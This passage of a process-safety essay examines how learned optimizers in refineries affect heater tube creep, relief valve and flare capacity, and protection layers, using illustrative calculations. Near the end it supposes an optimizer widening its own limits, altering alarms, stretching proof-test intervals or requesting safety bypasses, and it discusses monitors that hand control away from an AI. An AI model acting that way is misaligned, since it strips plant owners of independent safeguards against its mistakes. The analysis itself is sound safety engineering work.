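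Training is unlikely to correct this on its own. A heater tube can last more than a decade, so plant records may contain no failures for a model to learn from. In a simulator that leaves out creep, the tube never ages. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also give less weight to later rewards and penalties. With an illustrative discount of 0.1 percent an hour, the penalty for a failure 52,000 hours away would shrink by a factor of more than 10²².

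Optimization can also protect equipment. Steadier firing would reduce temperature swings and therefore fatigue, and Tesoro's replacement exchangers have an advanced control system to minimize deposits. An optimizer's effect on equipment life depends largely on the objective and limits its owners set.

### Putting damage into the optimizer's limits and objective

The simplest remedy is to give the optimizer the integrity operating windows as constraints. A limit such as "625°C for more than 24 hours" requires the control system to count hours as well as check the current temperature. Even then, the heater could run at 620°C without breaching the limit and use up the tubes' life in a little over three years. The informational limit therefore matters more with an optimizer than with operators who seldom approach the edge of the window.

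The owners could also add the cost of wear to the objective, which control engineers call health-aware control. Suppose a new set of tubes costs $2 million and lasts 100,000 hours at 600°C, and each additional 10°C earns $15 an hour. Wear at 600°C then costs $20 an hour. This illustrative table compares other temperatures with 600°C.

| Tube temperature | Change in earnings per hour | Change in wear per hour | Net change per hour |
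|---|---|---|---|
| 590°C | −$15 | −$10 | −$5 |
| 600°C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 610°C | +$15 | +$18 | −$3 |
| 620°C | +$30 | +$53 | −$23 |

Without the cost of wear, the optimizer would choose 620°C. With it, 600°C is the best of the four.

This cost covers new tubes but not a fire, and it is realistic only if the plant replaces the tubes on time. The owners could add the expected cost of an accident, but the optimizer would then weigh injuries against production, using a failure probability that nobody knows well. A firm limit on the total life used is easier to defend. For example, the owners could allow the tubes to use 8.8 percent of their life each year, as they would at a constant 600°C. The optimizer could then run at 610°C when prices were high, but it would have to make up for each of those hours with nearly two at 590°C.

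To enforce such a budget, the plant needs a running total of the damage. Lindblade, Ray and colleagues, of ExxonMobil, describe a web application that can help engineers keep one, using an industry standard for assessing equipment in service. The inputs include tube thickness, metal temperatures, pressures and the number of operating cycles. The calculation adds up the creep damage from each period to give the total life consumed. An optimizer could take that total as an input.

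The total is accurate only if the temperatures are. If the sensors read 10°C low, a tube at 610°C appears to be at 600°C, and its calculated life is almost twice its real life. The result also depends on the constant. With 30, which engineers sometimes use instead of 20, the calculated life at 610°C would be about 40,000 hours. The owners should therefore plan for a range of possible lives and leave a margin.

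Inspections should follow the same running total instead of the calendar. If the first inspection is due when a tube has used 30 percent of its life, it is due after 30,000 hours at 600°C but after only about 16,000 at 610°C. If the plant kept to 30,000 hours while an optimizer held the tube at 620°C, the tube would pass its calculated life before its first inspection. As at Richmond, inspectors also need to measure the parts likely to be wearing fastest, and those may change when the optimizer changes the operating conditions.

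An optimizer could change how a heater runs within a week, so the plant should review its windows and inspection plans before the optimizer starts and whenever someone changes the optimizer's objective or limits. After the Anacortes accident, CSB found that Tesoro's standard called for revalidating the windows only every ten years, and that its procedure for managing changes did not require anyone to consider them.

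No constraint can protect against a kind of damage that specialists have overlooked or whose published limit is wrong. With more resistant materials, protection depends less on getting those limits right, and Tesoro used better steel in its new exchangers. According to AIChE, most refineries and many of their units are operating well beyond their design lives. Their owners may need to replace the most vulnerable parts before letting an optimizer run the units harder.

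## Rising throughput and the capacity of relief and flare systems

Running a unit harder wears out its equipment sooner and increases the flow its relief valves must carry in an emergency. A relief valve's opening has a fixed size. The example column's engineers chose that size based on the feed rate and heat input they expected, and recorded those figures in the relief design basis along with the scenarios they considered. An optimizer can raise the column's feed rate and heat input above those figures without crossing any operating limit.

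### How engineers size a relief valve

Prophet and Houston write in *Pressure-Relief System Design* that the American standard API 520 covers the sizing and selection of relief valves. According to API, the companion Standard 521 covers the causes of overpressure, the flow each cause would release and the systems that dispose of that flow.

To size a relief valve, engineers first list everything that could raise the pressure too far, such as a blocked outlet, a cooling failure or a fire outside the vessel. They calculate the relief flow for each credible scenario and choose a valve large enough for the most demanding one. AIChE's *Avoid Pressure Relief System Pitfalls* points out that including an impossible scenario means designing for something that will never happen, while overlooking a real one may leave the valve too small.

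For a distillation column, the most demanding scenario is often a cooling failure. Heat keeps entering through the reboiler, and the vapor it produces has to leave through the valve:

relief flow = (heat entering − heat leaving) / latent heat

PTQ (2025), a refining journal, describes a propane-removal column whose largest relief load came from a total loss of cooling, with the louvers of its air-cooled condenser stuck shut.

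The engineers then convert the flow into a valve area. For a gas or vapor that reaches the speed of sound in the valve, the relation is:

A = W/(C × K × P) × √(TZ/M)

Here W is the mass flow, P the absolute pressure at the valve inlet, T the absolute temperature and M the molar mass. Z corrects for departures from ideal-gas behavior, C depends on how the vapor expands, and K combines corrections for the nozzle and the downstream pressure. If the column makes the same products at a higher rate, only W changes, so the required area grows in proportion to the flow.

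Suppose the column's relief study assumed 100 tons an hour of feed and 75 tons an hour of vapor from the reboiler. Since 30 percent of the feed turns to vapor as it enters, a total loss of cooling would send 105 tons of vapor an hour to the relief valve. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Scenario | Relief flow in the study (tons an hour) | Area needed | Area needed with 15% more feed and heat |
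|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling | 105, as vapor | 120 cm² | 138 cm² |
| Blocked outlets during filling, feed pump at its maximum | 130, as liquid | 21 cm² | 21 cm² |
| External fire | 30, as vapor | 34 cm² | 34 cm² |

Loss of cooling determines the size of the column's relief valve. Valves come in standard sizes, so engineers usually round up, and this one has an orifice area of 132 cm², 10 percent more than required.

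The last two rows do not change because neither the fire nor the pump's maximum flow depends on the operating rate. Faulk and Ng, in *Evaluating Impact of Increasing Unit Throughput*, warn against generalizing from such cases. The blocked-outlet scenario could also depend on throughput if engineers had based its flow on the normal feed rate or had subtracted the normal flow through another open outlet.

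### Throughput creep

Small increases in capacity can escape review. Amin, Aloufi and colleagues, of Saudi Aramco and the relief-system consultancy Smith & Burgess, call this "capacity creep". For example, staff may change a control valve's internal parts to let more fluid through, and skip the relief review because the change seems insignificant.

An optimizer can cause the same creep without any change to the equipment. Suppose it raises throughput by 2 percent by using the extra cooling available on cold nights, and by another 2 percent when engineers relax a bound that has caused no trouble. Seven such steps compound to about 15 percent. The fifth step uses up the relief valve's spare capacity, but operators can't see this from the control room because the pressure is still normal.

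There is good evidence that plants outgrow their relief systems, although none of it involves a learned optimizer. ioMosaic's *Validate Relief System Performance and Flare System Capacity* describes refinery units running at feed rates above those in their relief documents. In a petrochemical unit that Prophet and Houston's company studied, 41 percent of the systems and calculations showed too little relief capacity. The blocked-outlet cases among them occurred mainly because nobody had considered relief when throughput or temperature increased.

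The growth of individual plants is harder to estimate. Amin and colleagues calculate that average throughput per US refinery rose by nearly 20 percent from 2008 to 2023, as total capacity grew by 3 percent and the number of refineries fell by about 16 percent. But if the refineries that closed were small, the average would have risen even with little growth at the others.

A relief system may also have been deficient before the optimizer was installed. A talk at an AIChE conference reported a deficiency rate of 25 to 35 percent across more than 80,000 relief devices. An older review of 272 process units, reported by Chemical Online (1999), found about 10,000 deficiencies, including missing, undersized and badly installed devices.

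### The column with 15 percent more heat

With 15 percent more feed and heat, the column takes 115 tons of feed an hour at a reboiler duty of 86. Both values are within the optimizer's setpoint bounds. A total loss of cooling would now send about 121 tons of vapor an hour to a valve that can carry 115.5, so the valve is about 5 percent too small.

The problem may not be visible from the feed rate alone. At 100 tons of feed and a duty of 90, the column makes 120 tons of vapor an hour, although its throughput has not changed.

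A valve that is 5 percent too small would probably not let the column rupture. Suppose it opens at 6.0 bar above atmospheric pressure and has to keep the pressure below 6.6. The flow through it rises with absolute pressure, so it could carry the extra vapor at about 6.95 bar. This exceeds the design limit but is far below the 20 bar at which a new shell would burst. The pressure might not rise that far, because the liquid boils at a higher temperature as the pressure rises, and so takes in less heat from the steam.

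Even so, a team doing a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) should no longer credit the valve with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 for this scenario. That credit assumes that an open valve keeps the pressure within its limit, which the relief study no longer supports. In the base case, if the control failure cuts off all cooling, losing the credit raises the calculated rupture frequency from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, five times the target. The owners could restore the credit with a new calculation or a larger valve. The valve keeps its credit for an external fire because that load has not grown.

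If the column exceeded the valve's capacity for only a tenth of the year, its average rupture frequency would still be about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 11 times the base case.

### Pressure in the flare header

The relief valve discharges into a flare header, a large pipe that collects vapor from many valves and takes it to the flare. The pressure drop from friction along this pipe grows roughly with the square of the flow, so 15 percent more flow increases the drop by about 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

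Pressure in the header pushes back on the relief valves and can stop them from opening fully. Prophet and Houston's study used a limit of 10 percent of the opening pressure for conventional valves, which would be 0.6 bar for the column. If the header's pressure drop was 0.5 bar in the original design, it would now be about 0.66 bar. The square rule overstates the increase because vapor is denser at higher pressure and moves more slowly, but the corrected figure of about 0.63 bar is still above the limit.

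The header can therefore be too small even when every valve is large enough. More flow also increases the heat radiated by the flare and the amount of liquid that the drum at its base must catch.

### Several units at full load together

A failure of power or cooling water can make many units relieve at once. PTQ describes a column whose largest relief load came from a partial power failure. A total power failure set the flare's size, however, because other equipment would relieve at the same time as the column.

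According to *Using Instrumented Systems for Overpressure Protection*, the methods in API 521 basically require a header sized for the worst case, with all affected vessels venting together. If the engineers assumed that every unit would be at full load, an optimizer affects whether the header is large enough only when it takes units beyond the documented loads. Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliability-based approach reduces flare design relief load* describes a less conservative method, in which engineers choose an acceptable frequency for overloading the flare and then design for the combinations of failures that are credible at that frequency. This calculation can go wrong if it treats the units' loads as independent and one optimizer then controls them all.

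Suppose five columns share a flare that can handle any four of them at full load, and the site loses all cooling once in ten years. If each column runs at full load for a fifth of the year, independently of the others, all five do so together for about three hours a year. A cooling failure would happen during those hours about once in 31,000 years. Suppose instead that one optimizer runs all five at full load whenever prices are favorable, still for a fifth of the year. They are then at full load together for about 1,750 hours a year, and a cooling failure would happen during those hours about once in 50 years, although no column runs at full load more often than before.

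These illustrative figures exaggerate the contrast, because human planners also respond to prices and real columns were never fully independent. The flare's owners would still need to check what the original study assumed before putting several units under one optimizer.

### The relief system at Texas City

At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the relief and blowdown system could not handle the flow that reached it because operators had overfilled a column, not because throughput had risen. According to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped liquid into the 170-foot column for more than three hours without letting any out. Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, and its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves far below from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch (psi).

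The valves opened, and the column did not rupture. For six minutes, the valves sent liquid to a blowdown drum, which was meant to catch liquid while vapor left through an open stack. The drum and stack, which held about 22,800 gallons compared with the column's 154,800, overflowed. The system had no flare to burn the vapor safely.

The CSB also found that the relief system was too small for a cooling failure. In 2003 the refinery lowered the column's maximum pressure from 70 to 40 psi because of corrosion. A relief valve passes less vapor at lower pressure, but nobody installed larger valves or reduced production capacity. The recent calculations were also based on the false assumption that some cooling would continue.

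| Case at the 40 psi rating | Vapor flow (pounds an hour) |
|---|---|
| Required after a total loss of cooling | 525,215 |
| Capacity of the valves without a header | 416,467 |
| Capacity with a 20-inch header | 378,862 |
| Capacity with the actual 14-inch header | 213,339 |

The system could carry only about 40 percent of the required flow, and the header accounted for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. A contractor had reported in the 1980s that the header was too small. The shortfall shows how a lower pressure rating can make a relief system inadequate even when throughput is unchanged. The lack of vapor capacity did not cause the explosion, however, because the valves were discharging liquid that day.

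Managers had several chances to find or fix these problems. Budget cuts delayed a study of the unit's relief valves and header, and a separate review of the valves was due eight days after the explosion. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the unit to a flare, but the refinery chose a cheaper option. The CSB noted that many of the refinery's other units also lacked up-to-date relief studies.

A better relief system would not have removed the accident's other causes. The level transmitter showed a falling level as the column overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm failed. Operators were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 consecutive days. All 15 people who died were in or near office trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet to the drum. A large enough drum connected to a flare would probably have contained the release despite the overfilling, and moving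 the trailers would have saved lives even without such a drum.

### A ceiling taken from the relief study

The simplest way to keep an optimizer within the relief system's capacity is to give it a ceiling from the relief study. For the example column, the feed and reboiler duty would have to satisfy:

0.3 × feed + reboiler duty ≤ 115.5 tons an hour

The column already has a similar limit of 115 tons an hour for its condenser on a hot day. But the condenser can handle more vapor in cold weather, so an optimizer that tracks its capacity will raise that limit. The relief valve's capacity stays the same, because it has to work when there is no cooling. The column therefore needs both limits. Engineers should fix the relief limit in the control system, somewhat below 115.5 tons an hour to allow for measurement errors, and raise it only after a new relief study.

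An optimizer that controls several units also needs a limit on the combined relief load they would produce if they all lost power or cooling at the same time. Otherwise, each unit could stay within its own limit while the total exceeded the flare's capacity.

If the ceiling limits production too much, the owners could install a larger valve or add a second one. They could first try a dynamic simulation, which tracks pressure and flows over time. According to Prophet and Houston, this typically gives a lower relief load than the simple calculation. It can also reveal problems the simple calculation leaves out, such as a surge in liquid level in PTQ's propane-removal column.

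### Revalidation and the legal duties

In the United States, the main legal duty comes from the process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. E2G's *Are There Gaps in Your Pressure Relief Program?* explains that the rule requires plants to document the design of their relief systems and the basis for that design. CSB adds that the design must follow recognized good engineering practice.

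The rule also requires a formal review of changes. Hutchinson, of the technology company Axens, says this review should cover any change in a unit's rate, and that the plant must then update the relief design basis and consider the effect on the flare.

Throughput creep can escape this requirement because people normally treat a setpoint move within documented limits as operation rather than a change. The rule also requires safe upper and lower limits for the process, along with the consequences of exceeding them. If the owners include the relief ceiling in those limits, raising it becomes a change that requires review. They must also keep the list of limits current. At Texas City, the list still showed the column's pressure limit as 70 psi two years after the refinery had lowered it to 40 psi.

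Periodic revalidation can catch what reviews of individual changes miss. Amin and colleagues recommend starting with the plant's current flows and temperatures and checking that the installed equipment matches the drawings. Engineers then recalculate every scenario and test the flare against site-wide failures. Standards also change, and while earlier editions of API 521 largely treated overfilling distillation columns as not credible, the 2020 edition is much stricter.

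E2G's *Ensuring Pressure Relief System Integrity Using a Comprehensive PRS Audit Approach* recommends an audit at least as often as the hazard study, which US plants must revalidate every five years. Both E2G and Smith & Burgess sell this kind of work, but the advice is reasonable, and five years may be too long for a plant with an optimizer. The column's control system could calculate the potential relief load every hour and trigger a review if the load exceeded the 105 tons in the study.

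### Trips in place of relief capacity

A plant can also use a trip to reduce the relief load or replace a relief valve. *Using Instrumented Systems for Overpressure Protection* reports that since 1996 the American pressure vessel code has set conditions for protecting equipment without a relief valve. The fourth edition of API 521 recommended replacing relief valves with trips only where the valves were impractical. Such trips have since become more common. In *Choosing HIPS over PRV*, Summers (2018) observes that the name "high integrity protective system" now applies to almost any trip that reduces the need for relief. She notes that these systems are more complex than relief valves but finds a strong case that they reduce risk as much.

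The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much of the relief protection the trip replaces. If the column had no relief valve, its steam trip would need a PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.005 just to meet the target in the base case. The trip would have to be SIL 3 to leave room for other causes. Alternatively, the owners could keep the existing trip and add a second, independent SIL 2 trip to replace the relief valve's credit. Engineers Ireland's *Is there a way to protect piping from overpressure events* likewise says that such systems may need SIL 2 or SIL 3.

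The column's relief valve is only 5 percent too small, so a less demanding trip could be enough. A separate trip could stop the feed at high pressure. If the steam trip failed but the feed trip worked, the reboiler would still make 86 tons of vapor an hour, which the relief valve can carry. If the feed trip had a PFD of 0.05, which is in the SIL 1 band, the calculated rupture frequency would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, within the target. The feed trip would have to be independent of the steam trip.

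Trips can also reduce the load on a shared flare, but only if they do not fail together. Suppose five columns each have a steam trip with a PFD of 0.005, and the flare can handle the load from only one column whose trip has failed. If the trips fail independently, the chance that two or more fail during the same loss of cooling is about 1 in 4,000. If 5 percent of trip failures have a cause that disables all five trips at once, that chance roughly doubles.

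The people who run a plant also have to know when it relies on trips in this way. Amin and colleagues studied a 15-year-old plant that separates gas, oil and water, and found that its relief and flare design depended on several high-integrity trips, because the flare was large enough only if they worked. The trips were missing from the plant's list of critical instruments, hazard analyses, maintenance program and operator training.

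## Whether an independent safety system makes the optimizer's behavior irrelevant to safety

A defender of learned control could accept that optimizers may affect demands, bypasses, steel and relief loads, and still ask why they deserve special attention. Designers of a safety instrumented system (SIS) assume that control has failed. The example column's trip closes the steam valve at 5.0 bar whether a stuck valve, a tired operator or a neural network raised the pressure. The defender could argue that if the trip protects the column whatever the controller does, nobody needs to know how the controller works.

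### The case for irrelevance

One argument for this claim is that engineers can prove little even about ordinary control software. Markussen and colleagues point out that such software cannot be tested exhaustively because there are too many possible combinations of inputs. Years of trouble-free operation do not prove that it won't fail, since the next combination of inputs may be new. Engineers therefore assume that control functions will sometimes fail and put independent safety functions behind them. On this view, a learned optimizer poses the same problem as ordinary control software.

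Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, give the claim its fullest defense. They start from the difficulty of proving that an AI controller is safe. Testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for a critical function, so developers must either understand the model's inner workings or check its outputs. Both options reduce the benefit of using AI. Requiring developers to understand the model tends to exclude the most capable networks, and checking outputs discards any move the rules do not accept, even if it is better than what a conventional controller would do.

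They therefore recommend getting safety from another part of the system. A car's adaptive cruise control, for example, can use AI because a separate function, built from radar and simple rules, prevents collisions.

One proposal for a plant that already has a verified, independent safety function is to add the AI and a monitor while keeping the old controller. In each control cycle, the monitor selects whether the AI or the old controller will operate the valves in the next one. It selects based on the state of the process, not the AI's proposed moves, so the AI can try unusual moves as long as the process stays within bounds. On the column, for example, the AI might adjust the steam freely until the pressure reached 4.6 bar, when the old controller would take over.

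The monitor in this design is meant to prevent unnecessary shutdowns, since the trip already provides safety. The owners only have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot affect the trip. They need no evidence about the AI itself, so Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the AI may even keep learning in service.

They also consider a plant with no independent safety function, where the monitor and the old controller must provide safety. The owners must then show that the monitor will hand over control in time, that the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Whether this is feasible depends on how fast the process can change.

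### The conditions its defenders attach

Winther and Fredriksen's argument that adding AI can leave safety unaffected requires the safety function to stay adequately independent and the old controller to trigger it no more often than is acceptable. Their analysis also leaves out the interaction between people and AI, which matters on the column because the operator's response to the alarm is one of the protection layers.

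Markussen and colleagues add that it may be possible to argue that AI in the control function does not harm safety if the trip's measurements are enough to describe the safe operating envelope. The column's trip measures only pressure, so it meets this condition for a cooling failure but not for corrosion. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor would not solve the corrosion problem, because returning control to the old controller does not restore lost metal.

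The conclusion about learning in service conflicts with TR 5469, which allows such learning only at usage level D, for AI with no effect on the safety function. Further learning cannot change the trip, as Winther and Fredriksen say, but it can change how often the pressure gets past the monitor. The plant's record of quiet operation would then apply to an earlier version of the optimizer.

### Objections from barrier management

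Opponents of the claim agree that plants should separate control from safety, but they doubt that separation is enough, because some hazards have no trip and the protection a trip provides depends on assumptions that the optimizer can invalidate. TR 5469 supports this position by placing AI that alters the demand rate at level C, which leaves owners to prove that their optimizer is irrelevant to safety.

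Two other papers from ESREL 2025, the European safety and reliability conference where Winther and Fredriksen presented their work, approach the question through barrier management. This is the Norwegian practice of defining and maintaining each protection layer throughout a plant's life. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the oil company Equinor, distinguishes AI that is itself a barrier, such as a program that shuts down equipment, from AI that affects how well other barriers perform. The second group includes AI that influences how operators carry out safety-critical tasks.

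The column's optimizer is not a barrier, but it could easily belong to the second group. Operators used to the optimizer correcting every upset may wait for it to correct the next one, which makes the alarm a weaker layer of protection even though nobody has changed it. Ringstad and colleagues offer a framework without measurements, and say that practical tools still need work. The framework's main advantage is that it starts from the barriers of a particular plant instead of from the AI model alone.

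The second paper, by Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), gives the view of the Norwegian regulator, Havtil. They write that nobody yet knows which new accident scenarios AI might introduce, or how its failures might contribute to familiar ones. In the projects they followed, companies often assessed one digital system at a time. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* adds that many developers from other industries know little about barrier management. Such a developer might not realize that a smaller pressure margin can mean the column no longer gets credit for the alarm.

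Havtil had received no reports of AI incidents, but this is weak evidence for or against the claim that an independent safety system makes the optimizer's behavior irrelevant to safety. Lootz and colleagues explain that the industry has no criteria for reporting such incidents and that they have seen no systematic reporting within companies.

### Accidents in which the protection worked as designed

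Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has long argued that safety requires controlling the whole system, including its managers and operators, not just preventing component failures. Her *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) lists overreliance on protection systems among the underlying causes of accidents. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

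Operators there were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. A high liquid level then triggered an automatic protection system, which closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

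According to Leveson, the protection devices at Moerdijk worked as designed. The case shows that a change elsewhere in a plant can invalidate the assumptions behind its protection while the protective equipment stays the same. An optimizer that raises the feed rate above the rate assumed in the relief study has a similar effect, although Moerdijk is not evidence about learned control because no optimizer was involved.

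Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, describe an accident at a computer-controlled batch reactor in England. The computer was programmed to hold all its outputs steady and sound an alarm if it detected a fault. It received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had barely begun to increase the cooling water. It held the cooling water at that low rate, as specified. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

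The relief valve opened, but the chemicals still escaped. Whether the protection succeeded, and so supports the irrelevance claim, depends on which hazard it was meant to prevent.

Leveson and Stephanopoulos also discuss the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, where the vent scrubber, flare, refrigeration and alarms were all out of action at the same time. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would have made this seem almost impossible, but pressure to save money had weakened all of them. Bhopal shows how a plant can lose the independence of its safety systems without anyone connecting them. This does not refute Winther and Fredriksen, because they require independence.

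### The column recalculated

The layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for the column assumed that pressure control would fail once in ten years. In one hypothetical scenario, an optimizer without a monitor instead causes one excursion a year and leaves the operator too little time to respond to the alarm. In a second, it also runs the column outside the conditions covered by its relief study. The table multiplies the excursion frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer, using 1 for any layer that can no longer be credited. All figures are illustrative.

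| Case | Excursions a year | Alarm | Trip | Relief valve | Ruptures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One excursion a year, no alarm credit | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, with no relief credit | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻³ |

The target is 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the frequency rises from one-twentieth of the target to 500 times the target. More frequent excursions account for a factor of 10, the alarm for another 10 and the relief valve for 100. The trip is the same in every row, and a proof test would give the same result each time. To meet the target by changing only the trip, the owners would need a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of no more than 0.1 in the first case, 0.001 in the second and 0.00001 in the third, which is the strictest limit of safety integrity level (SIL) 4.

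The last row shows how much risk reduction the owners can no longer justify. It doesn't show how often the column would burst, because a slightly undersized relief valve would probably still protect it. Multiplication slightly overstates the figure in the second row, but the more exact figure of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ is still above the target.

These changes are also likely to coincide. Suppose the relief valve is too small during only a tenth of the year. If excursions were equally likely at any time, the calculated frequency would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. But the optimizer pushes hardest when the column is full. If that put nine in ten excursions in the hours when the valve is too small, the frequency would be about 4.5 × 10⁻³ a year, or about eight times as high.

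Winther and Fredriksen could answer that their monitor exists to prevent the yearly excursion. Like any guard that stops nine excursions out of ten, it would bring the second row within the target. But the column would then meet its target only because the monitor worked, so the monitor's failure rate affects the column's safety, even though Winther and Fredriksen describe its role as ensuring reliability.

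### A trip that makes the demand rate irrelevant

The owners could also build a trip reliable enough for any number of demands. If the plant stays shut during repairs, the accident rate levels off at the trip's failure rate as demands increase. With the relief valve backing up the present trip, ruptures could therefore not exceed about 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

If dangerous trip failures were ten times rarer, even that upper limit would meet the target. Lundteigen and colleagues note that, unlike a required PFD, a required failure frequency does not depend on the demand rate. If 5 percent of failures affected both channels, adding a second complete channel would reduce dangerous failures of the whole trip to about 0.0006 a year and ruptures to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

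This is the best way to make the optimizer's behavior irrelevant to overpressure safety, but it requires a second transmitter, logic solver and steam valve. The relief valve would still have to be large enough, and every trip would still lead to a restart, which has its own risk.

### Checking the conditions in operation

Without such a trip, the claim holds only while certain assumptions about the column remain true. Leveson proposes using the assumptions behind a design as warning indicators, because most accidents follow a change in them. She argues that counting leaks, as plants commonly do, would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst could have revealed it. The table applies this idea to the column and the fired heater in the same plant, with illustrative warning signs.

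| Condition | What the plant can check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Every hazard the optimizer can cause has a protective layer | Wall thickness, running total of damage, new ways of operating | A heater tube uses more than 8.8 percent of its life in a year |
| Demands are as rare as assumed | Trips and near approaches, sorted by cause | Two trips in one year |
| The layers are independent | Shared signals, write permissions, time between alarm and trip | The trip's transmitter appears among the optimizer's inputs |
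| Relief capacity is sufficient | Potential relief load, calculated hourly | The load exceeds 115.5 tons an hour |
| Bypasses are as short as assumed | Hours in bypass and the conditions at the time | More than 44 hours a year, or mostly on hot afternoons |

Existing checks cover only part of this. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, explains that IEC 61511 requires plants to record failures of safety equipment and recalculate the PFD from experience. In the cases recalculated above, this check would reveal nothing wrong, because the trip has not changed. The standard also requires an independent functional safety assessment at regular intervals during operation, for example every five years. The assessors may notice that the LOPA's assumptions are out of date, but five years is a long time to wait. When a change to the optimizer prompts a review of the operating windows, that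 review should cover the LOPA too.

The first condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can monitor a hazard that is missing from the list. Leveson describes a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. An experienced team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a seal gas supply when another unit tripped. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A careful review can make the first condition more plausible but cannot prove it.

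The owners can make some of the other conditions true by design. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call protection systems one of the least effective and most expensive approaches to safety, and prefer to eliminate hazards. They give no figures for this ranking, and rebuilding an existing column with a stronger shell would be expensive. A smaller physical change, such as a restriction in the steam line, could enforce the cap of 79 tons an hour on the reboiler and keep the relief load within the valve's capacity whatever setpoint the optimizer chose.

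### Whether a good optimizer lowers the risk

Supporters of learned control can also argue that the comparison so far is one-sided, because a good optimizer may steady the pressure and avoid mistakes that tired operators make. Markussen and colleagues expect AI control of valves and pumps to reduce human error, and Ringstad and colleagues suggest that AI could help operators diagnose a problem when many alarms sound at once.

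How much an optimizer improves safety by preventing demands depends on how the column ran before. In the base case, even an optimizer that prevented every failure of pressure control would remove only 5 × 10⁻⁷ ruptures a year. One new excursion a century, too fast for the operator to catch, would cancel that gain. The benefit would be larger if operator mistakes had been causing one demand a year on the trip, with no credit for the alarm. An optimizer that prevented nine in ten of those mistakes would cut the rupture frequency from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, enough to bring the column within its target.

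The argument is therefore strongest for plants with unsteady manual control, such as the Yokkaichi column before it had a learning algorithm. It is weaker for a column that already runs steadily and whose owners want an optimizer to reduce its margins.

Part of the gain may also fade, because the operator might face fewer upsets but handle each one less well. According to Markussen and colleagues, research shows that people become less able to understand and reliably monitor a system as it grows more capable and complex. They add that small deviations are hard to notice, which is a problem for a plant that runs with small margins.

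This argument also undermines the claim that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety. If an optimizer can make the column safer by behaving well, it can also make the column less safe by behaving badly, so the owners need to know how theirs behaves.

### When the optimizer can change more than setpoints

The discussion so far has assumed that the optimizer can change only how the column runs. If it can also adjust alarm limits, perhaps to spare operators from false alarms, the alarm is no longer independent of it. If it can widen its own pressure limit, that limit no longer constrains it. The trip still works in both cases, but the owners should stop taking credit for the layer that the optimizer can alter.

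Access to maintenance decisions is more serious, because it affects the trip itself. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use advice from AI to justify longer test intervals. If the optimizer's software also scheduled proof tests, and extended the column's test interval from one year to three to avoid lost production, the trip's PFD would triple to about 0.0145. This could happen without any connection to the SIS if a planner accepted the software's schedule. Permission to request bypasses would also increase the PFD, and could raise it to 1 for hours at a time.

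If the optimizer were allowed to change the trip's setting or logic, it would become part of the safety function, and the argument from independence would no longer apply. Lootz and colleagues quote the chief executive of a major operator on the Norwegian continental shelf, who favors using AI to monitor safety barriers. He said that programmers traditionally write fixed logic for each barrier, while an AI agent "can handle thousands of such logics automatically". An agent that only read the barriers' status could stay outside the safety system. If it ran their logic, the plant would need another independent system to protect against the agent's mistakes.
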